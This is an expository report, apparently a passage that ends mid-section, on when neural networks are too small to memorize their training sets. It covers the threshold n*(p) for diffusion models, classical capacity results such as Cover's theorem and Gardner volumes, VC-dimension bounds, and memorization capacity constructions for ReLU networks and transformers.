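# Architectural regularization thresholds: when a training set is too large for a network to memorize

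## What it means for a network to be too small to memorize

An architectural regularization threshold is the training set size above which a neural network of a given size can no longer memorize its training examples, however long it trains. The term comes from work on diffusion models, which are used in image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, write the threshold as n*(p), where n is the number of training examples and p is the number of parameters in the network. If the threshold is low enough, a large dataset alone guarantees that a generator will not reproduce a photograph from its training set. It is still an open question how low the threshold is and whether something else prevents copying first.

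### Parameters, capacity and memorization

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a collection of examples called the training set. The networks in Bonnaire and colleagues' main experiments had 1 million to 16 million parameters, and the training sets held 128 to 32,768 grayscale photographs of faces. Each photograph was 32 pixels square, so each example is a list of d = 1,024 numbers.

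An architecture's expressive power is the set of functions it can represent as its parameters vary. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters. It can fit any two points that differ in x, but generally not three, however long it is trained. Its capacity, meaning the most it can store about its training data, is two points. Researchers measure the capacity of larger networks in examples or in bits. The memory that holds a network's parameters limits its capacity in bits. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, a network with p parameters can store at most 16p bits, though it may be able to use only a small part of that.

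A network can fail to reproduce its training set either because no setting of its parameters would reproduce it, or because such a setting exists but training has not found it. The threshold n*(p) concerns only the first kind of failure, and an experiment that stops after a finite time cannot easily distinguish the two.

Memorization means something different for each kind of network. For a classifier, which assigns labels to inputs, it means fitting labels that follow no rule. To test for this, experimenters give every training image a random label, and a network that gets them all right must have stored them individually. A generator memorizes when it produces near-copies of training examples. A language model memorizes when it holds information about particular training texts beyond what it has learned about language in general. It may hold this information without ever reproducing the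 text.

Results about classifiers do not carry over directly to generators. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, recall that deep classifiers can fit random labels perfectly, and that the same networks still do well on new images when trained on true labels. A classifier can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still generalize, but a diffusion model that has fully memorized its training set produces only copies. Yoon, Choi and colleagues, in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, describe generalization and memorization as mutually exclusive for this reason.

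This report uses two terms from the study of classifiers. The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model can just fit its training set with zero error. For a fixed network, this point is a number of examples, so it is the closest counterpart to n*(p) for networks trained on labelled data. Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and falls again as the model or the dataset grows. When the model grows rather than the dataset, the second fall occurs in networks that already fit every training example.

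### How a diffusion model generates

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Take a training example x, shrink it a little and add random noise:

y = a·x + σ·ξ

Here ξ is a list of d independent draws from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and σ sets the noise level. In Bonnaire and colleagues' set-up, a = e^(−t) and σ² = 1 − e^(−2t), so the image is intact at t = 0 and almost only noise remains at large t. Generation reverses this process, starting with pure noise and removing it in small steps until an image is left.

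Each step needs a direction, one that leads from the present noisy image towards more probable ones. The score supplies it. The score at y is the gradient of the logarithm of the density of noisy data, which is to say the direction in which log-probability rises fastest. A classical identity known as Tweedie's formula, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) places at the centre of the subject, connects the score to denoising:

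best guess of x given y = (y + σ²·score(y)) / a

The best guess is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability given y. Anyone who has the best denoiser can compute the score from it, and vice versa.

To train the network, we pick a training example, draw fresh noise ξ, combine them into y and compute the network's estimate s(y). The denoising loss is the average of ‖σ·s(y) + ξ‖² over the n examples and all possible noise. A single term is zero when s(y) = −ξ/σ. Different examples with different noise can produce the same y, so no network can make every term zero, and the minimum loss is above zero.

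Ideally, the loss would average over the true distribution of images, but that distribution is unknown and the training set is only a sample from it. The practical loss instead averages over the data points and keeps redrawing the noise (*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, 2026), and the memorization problem starts with this substitution.

### Why the exact minimizer copies

Under a squared-error loss the best answer at any y is an average, and with a finite training set it is an average over the training examples that could have produced y. The weight w_i of example x_i is proportional to exp(−‖y − a·x_i‖² / 2σ²), and the weights add up to one. The ideal denoiser for the training set is then

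D(y) = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n

and the score that goes with it, (a·D(y) − y)/σ², is the empirical score. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, prove that it minimizes the loss exactly, however one weights the different noise levels against each other.

Suppose the training set contains only the numbers 0 and 1, with a = 1, and the noisy input is 0.6. At σ = 1, the weights on 0 and 1 are 0.475 and 0.525, so the denoiser returns 0.525, a blend of the two examples. At σ = 0.1, the weight on 0 drops to about 0.00005, and the denoiser returns 1 to four decimal places. As the noise goes to zero, the output approaches the training example nearest the input.

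Generation ends with low-noise steps, which pull each sample towards its nearest training example. Baptista and colleagues prove that in the deterministic version of the process, which adds no fresh noise along the way, every path ends either at a training example or at a point equally far from two or more of them. For example, with two training points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a path ends at the origin if it starts exactly on the vertical axis between them, and only then. The paper conjectures that a path with a random start has zero probability of ending between examples, and its simulations support this.

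Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* that the true score has a higher training loss than the empirical score. The difference in loss at a given noise level equals the average squared distance between the two scores over noisy training data. For data in well-separated clusters, and at low noise, this difference is at least of order d/σ², even when the size of the training set is exponential in d. A sufficiently flexible network under a sufficiently strong optimizer will therefore tend towards copying the training data.

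With enough data, a model would stop copying even without help from the architecture, because a dense enough training set makes the empirical score nearly right. Bonnaire and colleagues note, however, that this takes a number of examples exponential in d, and no dataset comes near that number when d = 1,024. In practice, copying disappears at far smaller n. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) starts from the contradiction that the optimum of the loss can only replicate training data, yet state-of-the-art diffusion models generate new images. One possible reason is that these models have too few parameters to reach the optimum.

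### An illustration in one dimension

A made-up example shows how having too few parameters could keep a network from memorizing its training set. The training set is the whole numbers from 0 to 10, so n = 11 and d = 1, and the noise is fixed at σ = 0.1 with a = 1. The ideal denoiser returns 3 for inputs near 3 and 4 for inputs near 4. It switches between them around 3.5, over a stretch about 0.04 wide, where its graph has a slope of 25. The whole graph is a staircase with n flat steps joined by n − 1 steep ramps. A ramp made of straight lines has one kink at the foot and one at the top, so the staircase needs 2(n − 1) kinks, which is 20 in this example.

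A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units outputs a constant plus a weighted sum of those units. A ReLU unit passes on its input where that is positive and gives zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. *Best free knot linear spline approximation and its application to neural networks* (2024) explains that the network's output is therefore a chain of straight pieces, with each hidden unit contributing one kink. A network with 20 hidden units can produce the staircase for at most 11 points. Each unit has three parameters (an input weight, an offset and an output weight), so with the constant this network has 61, and in this toy setting n*(61) = 11. Each additional example requires two more units, or six parameters.

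In *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?*, Zeno, Ongie and colleagues (2023) find the same count, 2n − 2 units, for a network that also has a direct linear path from input to output. The ramps in their solution are much gentler than those of the ideal denoiser, because they run from the edge of one cluster of noisy data to the edge of the next. The count is unchanged because separating the flat steps takes the same number of units whatever the slope between them.

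Suppose the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 10. At this noise level, its denoiser returns the input almost unchanged in the interior and levels off at the two ends. A function with two kinks approximates it closely, so two hidden units are enough, and would still be enough for a million examples drawn from the same interval.

This difference in the number of parameters needed is why limiting a network's size can act as regularization, which is anything that keeps training from fitting accidental details of the training set. Familiar forms of regularization include penalizing large parameters and stopping training early, and Baptista and colleagues study both alongside a shortage of parameters. A network needs extra parameters to fit the peculiar details of each additional example, but not to fit structure that all the examples share. If the training set grows to the whole numbers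 from 0 to 999 and the network still has 20 units, a function with eleven wide steps would miss most examples by dozens. A sloping line that returns its input unchanged fits far better, missing by about 0.1, the size of the noise, and it doesn't pull towards any particular example.

A network can still copy some examples when the training set is past the threshold. With 12 points, the same network can keep eleven flat steps and run one long ramp through the remaining point. With 1,000 points, it can still give up to eleven of them a flat step and treat the rest smoothly. Having too few units prevents the network from copying the whole set, and in this example limits the copied share to about one in a hundred, but any particular example may still be copied.

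The kink count holds only for a single hidden layer. Deeper networks pass the output of one layer through the next, which can repeat a kink many times. *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that deep ReLU networks of fixed width can reproduce any chain of straight pieces using at most a number of parameters proportional to the number of kinks. A deep network therefore needs at most a constant factor more parameters than a shallow one, and it may need far fewer.

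Even spacing between examples is another simplification. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taking a Big Step* that when n points are drawn at random from an interval, the smallest gap shrinks roughly as 1/n². Some steps in a realistic staircase therefore become distinct only at very low noise, where the ramps between other examples are extremely steep.

Ye and colleagues find the same contrast in higher dimensions. They construct a ReLU network that approximates the empirical score with a number of parameters roughly proportional to n, and another that approximates the true score with a number that depends only on the dimension, the smoothness of the data density and the desired accuracy. Although the paper's abstract uses the word "requires" for the size of the empirical score's network, both results are upper bounds. They show that networks of these sizes suffice, but smaller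 ones might too, so the results are consistent with a threshold but don't prove that one exists.

The paper also compares how rough the empirical and true scores are. At low noise, the slope of the empirical score can grow as 1/σ⁴, whereas for Gaussian data the slope of the true score stays bounded. In the staircase example, the score's slope is about 2,400 at the middle of each ramp, compared with a magnitude of about 1 for standard Gaussian data at the same noise level.

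### Three regimes of dataset size and network size

Bonnaire and colleagues define the threshold in terms of the empirical score. For a given p, if n is larger than n*(p), the network is not expressive enough to represent the empirical score of the n examples. Instead, it learns a smooth interpolation that is approximately independent of the training set, and it does not memorize however long it trains. The threshold also depends on the data and the architecture.

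The definition combines a claim about expressive power with a claim about what the network learns instead of the empirical score, and the second does not follow from the first. In the staircase example, a network past its threshold could still use its units for a handful of copies. Only experiments can settle whether real networks do this.

With n on one axis and p on the other, the plane divides into three regions.

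| Region | If training stops early | If training never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization: n is small for the given p | Copies appear as soon as the samples are any good | Copies |
| Dynamical regularization: n is larger, but below n*(p) | New samples | Copies |
| Architectural regularization: n is above n*(p) | New samples | New samples |

In the middle region, the network has room for its training set but takes a long time to store it. Bonnaire and colleagues found that this time grows with n, while the time needed to produce good samples does not, so training can be stopped after the samples become good but before the network memorizes. Longer training therefore moves the line between copying and generalizing towards larger n. They traced this line on the face photographs for three training times and expect it to converge to n*(p) as training time increases, though their experiments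 did not reach that limit. In a simplified model that permits exact calculation, the threshold is n = p, where p is the number of random features in the network.

Other work agrees on the direction of the effect. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), a review of generative models for fluid flow, presents a similar diagram in which network size also shifts the boundary between generalization and memorization. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained image generators of three widths and found that the narrower ones stop memorizing at smaller training sets. This would happen if n*(p) rises with p, but finite training runs could also produce it if wider networks merely memorize faster.

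A network can also be so small that it learns nothing useful. Ye and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on points from four clusters in the plane. The smallest failed to capture the clusters, larger ones generalized in part, and the largest returned training points. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty (the samples are not copies) from fidelity (they resemble the true data), which the word "generalization" tends to blur. Pure noise, for example, is perfectly novel but has no fidelity. A network trained on more than n*(p) examples has some assurance of novelty, but its fidelity depends on whether it has enough parameters to capture the structure the examples share.

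### Testing for copies

Experiments on generators usually count a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training example is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest, a rule that goes back to Yoon and colleagues. For example, an image at distances 3 and 12 counts as a copy. According to Gu and colleagues, the factor of one third is an empirical choice that matches human judgement of what looks memorized. Bonnaire and colleagues applied the test to 10,000 generated images at each of 40 points during training, and they checked that the growth of memorization time with n does not depend on the exact cutoff.

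The test works because images have many dimensions. A new image is normally about equally far from its two nearest training examples, so the ratio of those distances is very unlikely to fall below one third by accident. Ratios that low are common for points on a line. In the staircase example, the test counts any number within a quarter of a whole number as a copy, which includes half of the numbers between 0 and 10.

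Near-duplicates in the training set cause the opposite error. If the set contains almost the same photograph twice, a faithful copy of it is about equally close to both versions and counts as new. Distances between raw pixels can also miss a copy that is slightly shifted or recoloured. Marion and Wu instead compare images by the features that a separate network extracts, and count a generated image as memorized when its similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6. Memorization percentages from papers that use different tests are therefore not directly comparable.

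## Theorems on how many examples a network can fit

Mathematicians have asked since the 1960s how many examples a network of a given size can fit. Most of their theorems are about classifiers, often with only two labels, because labelings are easy to count. The theorems cover expressive power alone, so a network "can fit" a labeling if some setting of its parameters produces it.

### Counting the labelings of a linear classifier

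The simplest network is a single unit. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weights define a flat surface through the origin (a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3), and the output for a point depends on which side the point is on.

There are 2^n ways to give each of n points in d dimensions one of two labels. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many of these labelings a linear threshold unit can produce. The result became known as Cover's theorem after he published it in a journal in 1965. It requires only that the points be in general position, which means that any d of them are linearly independent. In the plane, this means that no two points lie on the same line through the origin.

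Let C(n, d) be the number of labelings the unit can produce. The derivation, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out step by step, adds one new point to n old ones. Take any labeling of the old points that the unit can produce. If one of the surfaces that produce it passes exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, so the old labeling leads to two new ones. If no such surface exists, the new point can take only one label, and the old labeling leads to one. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, which leaves the same problem in d − 1 dimensions. Exactly C(n, d−1) labelings therefore count twice:

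C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

A single point can take either label, so C(1, d) = 2. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

C(n, d) = 2 × [B(n−1, 0) + B(n−1, 1) + … + B(n−1, d−1)]

where B(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m.

With two inputs the bracket is 1 + (n − 1), so C(n, 2) = 2n. The unit can produce 6 of the 8 labelings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labelings of four. The count is 2n because a line turning once around the origin passes over each point twice, and the labeling changes each time. If three points lie in the directions 0°, 60° and 120°, the unit cannot produce the two labelings in which the middle point differs from both of the others.

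Many units also add a constant to the sum, which counts as one more weight and allows the surface to miss the origin. A unit with two inputs and a constant has three weights and can produce all 8 labelings of three points, but only 14 of the 16 labelings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labelings it can't produce are those that give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the other label.

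### Two examples per weight

The fraction of labelings that the unit can produce, C(n, d)/2^n, equals the probability that a fair coin comes up heads fewer than d times in n − 1 tosses. The fraction is 1 when n is at most d. It is one half at n = 2d, because 2d − 1 tosses are as likely to give fewer than d heads as to give d or more.

The drop around n = 2d becomes steeper as the unit grows. With 10 weights, the fraction of labelings it can fit falls from 59% at 19 examples to 41% at 21. With 1,000 weights, it falls from about 99% at 1,900 examples to about 1.5% at 2,100. A large unit can therefore fit almost any random labeling when there are fewer than two examples per weight, and almost none when there are more. Cover concluded that a linear unit has a capacity of two patterns per weight, as earlier experimenters had conjectured.

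The argument also covers curved surfaces if the formula for the surface is linear in its adjustable weights. A unit that receives 1, x, y, x², xy and y² instead of x and y separates points with conic sections such as ellipses. It has six weights, so its capacity is 12 examples. The same reasoning applies to a two-layer classifier with a random, frozen first layer, because the second layer is a linear unit on fixed features.

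Cover also asked when the training examples determine the label of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if one surface that fits the examples would label it +1 and another would label it −1. When every labeling the unit can produce is equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is C(n, d−1)/C(n, d). For large d, this probability stays close to 1 until n = 2d and then falls as 1/(n/d − 1), reaching one third at four examples per weight. So even if the labels follow a linear rule, the examples do not determine the label of a typical new point until their number exceeds the unit's capacity. They can still make one label more likely, because most of the surfaces that fit the examples may agree on it.

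The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same capacity in papers of 1987 and 1988 by measuring volumes instead of counting. Krauth and Mézard (1989) explain her method in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*. All weight vectors of a fixed length form a sphere, and each example rules out the part of the sphere that gives it the wrong label. Gardner calculated the typical fraction of the sphere that remains after n random examples, using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets. This fraction falls to zero at n = 2d. Mathematicians have since proved this threshold, as Huang (2024) notes in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*.

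Gardner's method also gives answers that Cover's count does not. Suppose every example has to lie at least a distance κ from the surface, with inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian. *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) gives her formula for the number of examples per weight:

capacity(κ) = 1 / ∫ (z + κ)² φ(z) dz, with z running from −κ to infinity

Here φ is the Gaussian density. At κ = 0 the integral is one half and the capacity is 2. At κ = 1 the capacity is about 0.52, so requiring clear-cut answers reduces the unit's capacity by almost three quarters.

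Restricting weights to coarse values also reduces the number of examples a unit can fit. Krauth and Mézard calculated that a unit whose weights can only be +1 or −1 has a capacity of about 0.83 examples per weight. Their rough explanation is that only 2^d such weight vectors exist, so none is likely to fit all the examples once the fraction of the sphere that fits them drops to 1/2^d. By Gardner's formula, that happens at about 0.85 examples per weight. Huang proved that 0.833 is an upper limit, assuming that an explicit function has its maximum where numerical plots show it. Ding and Sun had already proved the matching lower limit under a similar condition.

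For a linear unit with real-valued weights, the set of weight vectors that fit the examples is convex, and *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) remarks that good algorithms can reach the capacity limit. A poor learning rule still falls far short. In the memory networks that Krauth and Mézard discuss, Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together, stores only about 0.14 random patterns per neuron, while the best possible rule stores 2.

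### VC dimension and the effect of depth

Theorists use a cruder measure for deep networks, the VC dimension, because no exact count like Cover's exists for them. A network shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labeling of them. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. A linear unit with d weights has VC dimension d, because it can produce all labelings of d points in general position but cannot produce two of the labelings of d + 1 points. This is half of Cover's capacity, which requires only that the unit can produce a typical labeling, not every one.

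Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, found how the VC dimension of a ReLU network depends on its p parameters and its L layers. For some constants c and C, the largest VC dimension such a network can have satisfies

c·pL·log(p/L) ≤ VC dimension ≤ C·pL·log p

The upper bound comes from counting labelings. When n is at least pL, a network of this size can produce at most (4e·n·L)^(pL) labelings of n points. This limit grows as a power of n, but the number of possible labelings, 2^n, grows exponentially, so once n exceeds a constant times pL·log p, the network cannot produce them all.

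The lower bound comes from a trick called bit extraction, which packs many labels into a single weight. For example, the binary weight 0.1011 can hold the labels 1, 0, 1, 1 of four examples. Each input specifies a weight and a digit. The first layer picks out the weight, and the later layers strip off its digits one at a time until they reach the specified one. In the simplest version of the construction by Bartlett and colleagues, 1,000 weights with 1,000 digits each hold arbitrary labels for a million points. The network has only 33,002 parameters but 5,003 layers.

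Depth matters in this way only for some kinds of unit. If every unit outputs 0 or 1 according to a threshold, the VC dimension is of order p·log p at any depth, because threshold units cannot pass the remaining digits on to the next layer as units with continuous outputs can. Koiran and Sontag (1997) showed in *Neural networks with quadratic VC dimension* that networks with continuous units can reach a VC dimension of p² or more. For ReLU networks, p² is also the maximum, up to a constant factor.

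### Fitting some sets and fitting every set

The VC dimension measures how many points a network can fit with any labels when the points are chosen as favorably as possible. In the bit-extraction example, the coordinates of the million points encode where to find each point's label, but photographs contain no such information. A guarantee about training sets in general must hold for every set of a given size.

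A network sometimes fails to shatter a set of points only because of their exact positions. For example, a linear unit with a constant cannot label three points on a line +1, −1, +1, but it can if the middle point moves slightly off the line. *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* therefore introduces a measure that disregards such cases. It is the largest k for which every set of k points has sets arbitrarily close to it that the network can shatter.

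Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters*, proved that for a network with p parameters there are sets of 2p + 2 points that it cannot shatter (fit under every labeling). These sets fill an open region, so the network still cannot shatter them if the points shift slightly. A network that can shatter every set of k points in general position therefore needs at least (k − 1)/2 parameters. According to Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, the bound applies to all piecewise-polynomial units, including ReLU, at any depth. A network with a million parameters may be able to shatter some set of billions of points, but there are sets of 2,000,002 points that it cannot shatter.

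The result is about the worst case, where both the points and the labels are as hard to fit as possible. It does not establish whether the network would fail on typical labels of those points, or on typical points.

### Constructions with a few parameters per example

Theorists prove that a certain number of parameters is enough by describing a network of that size for each dataset. In 1988 Baum showed that about n/d threshold units in one hidden layer can fit any two-class labeling of n points in general position in d dimensions. One construction divides the smaller class, which has at most n/2 points, into groups of d. A flat surface passes through the d points of each group and no others, and two threshold units can mark out a thin slab around that surface. The network outputs +1 inside the slabs and −1 outside. With d weights per unit, it uses about one weight per example. *Memory Capacity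 of Neural Networks with Threshold and Rectified Linear Unit Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for threshold networks with many layers, which answers a question that Baum left open.

A later construction by Zhang and colleagues works for any n distinct points and needs 2n + d parameters, as Yang and Yang (2026) recall in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*. It first projects the points onto a line along which they all differ, using d weights, and then gives each example its own ReLU unit with an offset and an output weight. Each unit switches on just before its own example, so it has no effect on the examples before it. The output weights can then be found one at a time. Suppose three examples land at 1, 2 and 3, the offsets are 0, 1 and 2, and the labels should be 1, 0 and 1:

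- At 1, only the first unit is on, with value 1, so its output weight is 1.
- At 2, the first unit contributes 2 and the second has value 1, so the second weight is −2.
- At 3, the first two contribute 3 − 4 = −1, so the third weight is 2.

The number of parameters needed to fit n arbitrary distinct points therefore lies between (n − 1)/2 and 2n + d, so the threshold n*(p) is proportional to p up to a constant factor.

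### Fewer parameters than examples

A network can fit n points with fewer parameters when the points keep some distance from each other. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that on the order of n^(2/3) parameters are enough to fit any labels if the ratio between the largest and smallest distances in the dataset is limited. They calculate that 0.7 million parameters are enough to classify one million images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into 1,000 classes, and that 4.5 million are enough for the 15.8 million labelled boxes in another collection, Open Images. The networks can be as narrow as three units per layer, but they have to become deeper as n grows. A ReLU network of fixed depth needs at least on the order of n/log n parameters, even for the set of points that is easiest to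 fit.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, brought the number down to about √n, or more exactly to order √(n·log n). Since a VC dimension of at most order p² rules out anything below √n, this is optimal up to a small factor. Their network has 12 units per layer and works in three stages:

1. It projects the points onto a line and stretches the line until neighbors are at least 2 apart, so that each point has a different whole-number part.
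2. It divides the line into intervals that contain equally many points. For each interval it stores two very long integers, one that strings together the positions of the points in binary and another that strings together their labels.
3. Given an input, it looks up the integers for the input's interval, extracts the stored positions one by one and compares them with the input. When it finds a match, it outputs the corresponding label.

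A million points are divided into about 4,460 intervals of about 224 points each. Each position takes at least 44 bits, so the integer for one interval is almost 10,000 bits long. Practical networks store each parameter in 16 or 32 bits.

If the depth is limited to about L layers, the construction by Vardi and colleagues needs about n/L parameters to fit n examples. Yang and Yang describe the trade-off between depth and width in more detail. If the spacing between data points shrinks no faster than a power of n, width times depth has to be about √n. Ignoring constants, a million examples need a network 100 units wide and 10 layers deep, or one 10 units wide and 100 layers deep. The number of parameters is roughly the width squared times the depth, so the first network has about 100,000 parameters and the second about 10,000.

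These results are consistent with Sontag's theorem, which is about networks that can fit points in any arrangement, including points that almost coincide. These results assume a minimum distance between points, which excludes some of those arrangements. In the construction by Vardi and colleagues, points that are closer together have longer binary positions, and extracting those positions takes more layers.

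Siegel showed that the number of parameters again has to be proportional to n if the distance between points can be exponentially small in n. His proof puts the points on a fine grid of T positions between 0 and 1 and assumes that the network can fit every labeling of any n of those positions. The network must then be able to switch from +1 to −1 within any n/2 neighboring pairs. There are on the order of T^(n/2) ways to choose the pairs, and one setting of the parameters can handle only a limited number of them because the architecture limits how often the output changes sign. A network with p parameters can produce only about T^p different sign patterns on the grid, and together these must cover all the choices. When T is exponentially large in n, whether they can depends mainly on the exponents, and p must be at least n/6.

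### The limit from numerical precision

Every construction that uses far fewer parameters than examples relies on weights with many bits, because the total number of bits limits how many functions a network can compute. A network with fixed wiring and p parameters of b bits each has 2^(pb) possible settings, so it can compute at most 2^(pb) different functions. There are 2^n binary labelings of n examples, so a network that can produce all of them needs pb to be at least n. The chance that it can produce a random labeling is at most 2^(pb − n). For example, a network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits can produce every labeling of at most 16,000 examples. With 16,020 examples, the chance that it can fit random labels is below one in a million.

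Vardi and colleagues prove a version of this bound that lets the wiring vary too, which adds a term of order p·log p for recording which units each weight connects. They also show that the bound is nearly attainable. For well-separated data, roughly n/B parameters of about B bits each are enough, for any B up to about √n.

The same count applies to more than two labels if each example counts as the number of bits needed to specify its label. One label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so arbitrary labels for a million images take about 10 million bits. To fit such labels, the network of 0.7 million parameters that Park and colleagues describe for ImageNet needs at least 14 bits per parameter on average. For the linear unit with weights of +1 or −1, b is 1 and the limit is one example per weight, which is close to the actual capacity of 0.83.

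This bound requires no assumption about depth, spacing or training. It is only an upper limit, so the number of bits per parameter that trained networks use in practice must be measured.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate between attention layers, which let each position in a text draw on the others, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved that a transformer can store one label, such as the next token, for each of n sequences using about √n parameters, and that this is the minimum, both up to logarithmic factors. The length of the sequences has little effect on the number of parameters needed because the same parameters are used at every position.

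About √(nm) parameters are enough for a transformer to output a separate label for each of the m tokens in every sequence. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that this many are also necessary for transformers with hardmax attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring positions. For a million sequences of 100 tokens, the requirement rises from about 1,000 parameters with one label per sequence to about 10,000 with one label per token, ignoring constants and logarithms. They conclude that attention identifies a sequence efficiently and that the feed-forward layers are the bottleneck, since they must attach a label to every token. The counting bound holds here too, so a transformer with only √n parameters would need on the order of √n bits per parameter.

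Härmä, Pietrasik and Wilbik (2024), in *Empirical Capacity Model for Self-Attention Neural Networks*, report that transformers trained with current algorithms memorize less than their theoretical capacity, and that how much they memorize depends heavily on the content. In *Capacity Matters* (2025), Changalidis and Härmä trained transformers on facts from a medical knowledge graph. The size of the vectors that represent tokens largely determined how much the models memorized, while extra layers helped little and sometimes hurt on simpler data. In the theorems on ReLU networks, by contrast, depth is what allows a network to store more examples than it has parameters. One explanation for the difference is that training does not find solutions that pack thousands of labels into the digits of one weight. Vardi and colleagues left open whether standard training can ever reach a solution with far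 fewer parameters than examples.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measures capacity by searching for the narrowest transformer that reaches 100% accuracy on a given dataset, or the largest dataset on which a given transformer does so. A poor learning rate, weight decay or schedule can keep a model from memorizing data it has the capacity to fit, so the search covers these settings too. The results are lower bounds on capacity because the search can still miss settings that work.

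### Why the parameter count does not fix the threshold

For a network with one million parameters, the theorems allow very different numbers of binary-labelled examples:

| Network and data | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Linear unit, weights of +1 or −1, random labels | about 830,000 |
| Linear unit, real-valued weights, random labels | about 2 million |
| ReLU network that must fit every labeling of every set of distinct points | at most 2,000,001 |
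| Any network with fixed wiring and 16-bit parameters, random labels | at most 16 million |
| Very deep ReLU network, well-separated points, unlimited precision | tens of billions, leaving out constants |

The notation n*(p) therefore omits the threshold's dependence on depth, numerical precision and the spacing of the data. It works best within one family of networks whose width varies while depth and precision stay fixed.

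Spacing matters little for images. Two different grayscale images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels of gray differ by at least one level in one pixel, and by at most 255 levels in all 1,024. The largest distance is therefore at most 255 × 32 = 8,160 times the smallest, so thousands of distinct images of this kind cannot have the exponentially small gaps in Siegel's theorem. Apart from the limited precision of parameters, the theorems thus provide no reason for a deep network to need parameters in proportion to the number of images.

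A generator has to store more per example than a classifier. An image of 1,024 random pixels with 256 levels each contains 8,192 bits, so a network with one million 16-bit parameters could store at most 1,953 such images exactly. Photographs of faces are far more regular than random pixels, and near-copies need fewer bits than exact ones, so the limit for faces is higher, but this calculation does not establish how much higher. The constructions do not provide a matching lower limit. They produce the right output at n isolated points, but a denoiser that copies its training images has to return the right image from a whole region of noisy inputs around it, at every noise level.

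## A solvable model in which the threshold can be calculated

*Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2026) calculates when a network can match the empirical score on noisy inputs around all its training examples. The threshold n = p comes from its model, where p is the number of random features. Bonnaire and colleagues add a theory of how training approaches this threshold.

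### The data and the network

Each training example is a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. Noisy data have the same distribution, because a² + σ² = 1, so the true score at every noise level is simply −y. The network that has to learn it is a random-feature network:

s(y) = A·g(W·y/√d) / √p

W is a fixed table of random numbers with p rows and d columns. Multiplying an input by W gives p numbers, and g, a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, acts on each of them separately. The p outputs of g are the features. Training changes only A, which has d rows and p columns, so each of the d output coordinates has p trained weights of its own.

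The output is linear in A, so the denoising loss is quadratic in the weights. With a small penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, and a formula gives the weights at that minimum. George and colleagues study this minimum, which training would approach if it ran forever, so their result is not due to a lack of training time.

They let n, p and d grow together in fixed ratios, so that random fluctuations average out and the errors approach smooth curves. They calculate average errors and expect, but do not prove, that the errors of individual networks are close to these averages. Their simulations with d = 100 agree closely with the curves.

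### Gaussian equivalence and linear pencils

The nonlinear function g makes the errors hard to calculate. The input to each feature is a sum of many small random terms, so it is approximately a standard Gaussian variable u. If g(u) has mean zero, it splits into a linear part, c·u, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with u. According to the Gaussian equivalence principle, replacing the remainder with independent Gaussian noise of the same variance leaves the training and test errors unchanged when n, p and d are large. For a ReLU unit shifted to have mean zero, c is one half and the linear part accounts for 73% of the variance.

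The remainder makes memorization possible. At low noise, all noisy versions of one training example have nearly the same remainder in each feature, while the remainders of different examples are unrelated. Each example therefore has a random fingerprint of p numbers, which lets the network respond to it differently from the rest.

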